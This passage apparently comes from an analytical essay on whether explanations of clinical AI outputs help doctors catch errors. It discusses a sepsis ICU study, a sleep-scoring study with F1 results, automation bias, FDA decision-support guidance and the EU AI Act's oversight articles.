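Time pressure would probably make explanations less useful for catching the AI's errors, because checking an explanation takes time. But a box around a fracture that the reader would otherwise have missed might help her more when she is hurried. None of the clinical experiments above varied time pressure, so the size of either effect is unknown.

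On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague. She has more ways to discover that the AI's advice is wrong than she would in an experiment, so an explanation may add less. But it could also be more useful, for instance if it names a lactate result that she can have repeated.

Over months of use, clinicians could learn where a model fails, or they could stop checking for failures. They could also lose some of the skill they need to judge the model's explanations. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists detected less without AI after using it routinely than they had before.

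Responsibility for the outcome might make a doctor check an explanation more carefully. It might also make her follow advice that she could cite in her defence, or reject advice that departs from guidelines. The experiments did not vary who would be held responsible for a mistake, so these effects are also guesses.

### Treating sepsis in intensive care

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues observed 24 intensive care clinicians using the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model was trained on the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four past patients. They had no AI for the first patient and a text recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart comparing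 five treatments and showing how often clinicians had chosen each.

Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with words alone, but their decisions hardly changed. They chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time with every version of the AI, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. With 24 decisions per display, that is 10 decisions compared with 8.

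These figures do not show whether the clinicians were right to hold back, because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. Sivaraman and colleagues also chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

The recordings show behaviour that an experiment with two answer buttons would miss. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, two accepted at least part of every recommendation, and three either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by giving the fluid but not the vasopressor, or giving the fluid first and waiting to see whether blood pressure rose. A clinician who does this can limit the harm from a wrong recommendation without deciding that it is wrong.

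An explanation sometimes gave clinicians a reason to reject the advice, though not always a sound one. One clinician could not see why low blood urea should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the AI's advice. But the SHAP chart explained only why the model had grouped this patient with certain others, not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group.

Eleven clinicians said they would next want information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. One said they would do these checks because the AI's recommendation differed from their own view. On a real ward, a recommendation could improve care by prompting an examination, with or without an explanation. The study could not measure this because there was no patient to examine.

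### Scoring arousals in sleep recordings

The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues came closer to everyday work. All eight scorers had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, and they marked arousals in about three hours of each recording, using software built for the task. The transparent AI had a 30% advantage over the black box when scorers checked their finished work, but this is weaker evidence than it looks.

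Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the recordings could account for differences between conditions. Kraft and colleagues also calculated the 30% by comparing ratios of the scorers' F1 to the AI's F1 on the same recording. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of true arousals found.

| How scorers used the AI | AI alone (F1) | Scorers with AI (F1) | Ratio | Median time |
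|---|---|---|---|---|
| To check finished work, black box | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| To check finished work, transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| From the start, black box | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| From the start, transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 min |

*Results against the clinical standard on which the AI was trained, from Kraft and colleagues.*

In the checking conditions, the scorers' F1 was about 13% higher with the transparent AI. The rest of the advantage, roughly half, arises because the AI did worse on that recording, which raises the ratio. When the AI helped from the start, the scorers' F1 was lower with explanations, but the ratio was still higher. The study therefore cannot show whether the explanations made the scorers more accurate.

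The average F1 stayed at 0.57 with both kinds of AI help when measured against the second standard, which combined the scorers' unaided marks with the clinic's. The scorers found more of the true arousals (84% instead of 69%), but fewer of their marks were correct (44% instead of 51%). They added many events that the AI suggested and rarely deleted their own. This standard is not very reliable, because the people who created it agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

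The explanations showed the scorers that the model relied most on breathing and pulse, whereas professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data from what a human evaluator normally looks at, and another wanted it to give brain waves priority. Even so, the scorers' average trust was 8.8 out of 10 for the transparent AI and 7.3 for the black box. Their higher trust may have been reasonable, since breathing and pulse often change during an arousal. But it shows that experts can notice that a model relies on an unexpected cue and still trust it more than a model that gives no explanation.

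Sessions took about twice as long with explanations, partly because the protocol required scorers to engage with them. In practice, a busy scorer could skip them. Seven of the eight scorers would use the system as it was or with small changes.

Habits can form quickly. In the last session, one scorer looked only at the events the black-box AI had suggested, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. This scorer thought the AI marked 95% of arousals correctly. Judged against the consensus standard, only about a quarter of the scorer's own marks were correct, with or without the AI's help.

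### Evidence from live care

To find out whether explanations help patients, researchers would have to compare the results of real care when a model's output comes with an explanation and when it doesn't. Bjelogrlic and colleagues call for randomised trials of transparency that measure outcomes such as patients' own reports of their health. Even trials of medical AI that don't test explanations are uncommon. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the United States, of which 22 had been validated in randomised trials. They also report that most diagnostic AI in clinical use shows no explanation, so hospitals' routine records contain few cases with explanations to compare with the rest.

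The studies closest to real work also provide little evidence about hospitals outside the model's training data. The sleep recordings came from the same clinic as the model's training data, and Kraft and colleagues chose recordings on which the model performed well. The sepsis patients came from the database that had supplied the training data. Neither study tested whether explanations help clinicians when a distribution shift has made the model worse.

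### What regulators assume

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. The latest guidance on this exemption from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*. The FDA regulates software outside the exemption as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

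FDA mainly wants developers to describe their software rather than supply heat maps. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers provide the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review reports that FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

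This test assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so and will notice if that basis is unsound. The experiments give little support for this assumption. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased advice misled clinicians even when they had a heat map. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments tested explanations of single outputs instead of the documentation that FDA recommends. A statement that a model was trained only on adults could warn a children's hospital before anyone sees an output, which no heat map does. FDA's attention to urgency also makes sense, since a doctor with seconds to decide cannot review much.

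The exemption can also cover software that does not explain its output. Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model as exempt from review before sale and describe it as a black box that performs poorly at new sites.

The European Union's AI Act takes a stricter approach to high-risk systems, which include most medical AI. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and any technical means of explaining its outputs. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Under an amendment that came into force in July 2026, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

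The weak results for heat maps show that a developer cannot meet the duty in Article 14 just by adding one. They do not show that the duty is misguided, because Article 14 does not require any particular kind of explanation. A radiologist's power to override an output protects the patient only if she recognises that the output is wrong, and being aware of automation bias may not be enough to ensure that she does. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite an experiment by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI did not eliminate the bias among people making diagnoses with a language model.

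### Accountability and patients

Explanations may be useful even if they do not improve decisions. After a patient is harmed, a stored explanation could help investigators work out whether the model used a hospital marker or a real sign of disease. The explanation would have to be faithful to what the model used, because an inaccurate one could mislead investigators.

Many patients also want explanations. In a survey that Hekler and Buettner cite, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable AI system even though it was more than 98% accurate. The preference seems to depend on how researchers ask. When British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system for health care, 86% to 92% of participants chose the more accurate one. Patients mostly want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment. They can't learn this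 from a ranked list of laboratory values, but a doctor can often explain it without knowing how the model works.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked clinicians, patients, students and other staff at Geneva University Hospitals what they would need in order to accept clinical AI. Human review of automated decisions had the most support, from 84% of participants. If reviewers accept most of the model's wrong outputs, as physicians did in the ChestAId experiment, that review protects patients less than they expect.
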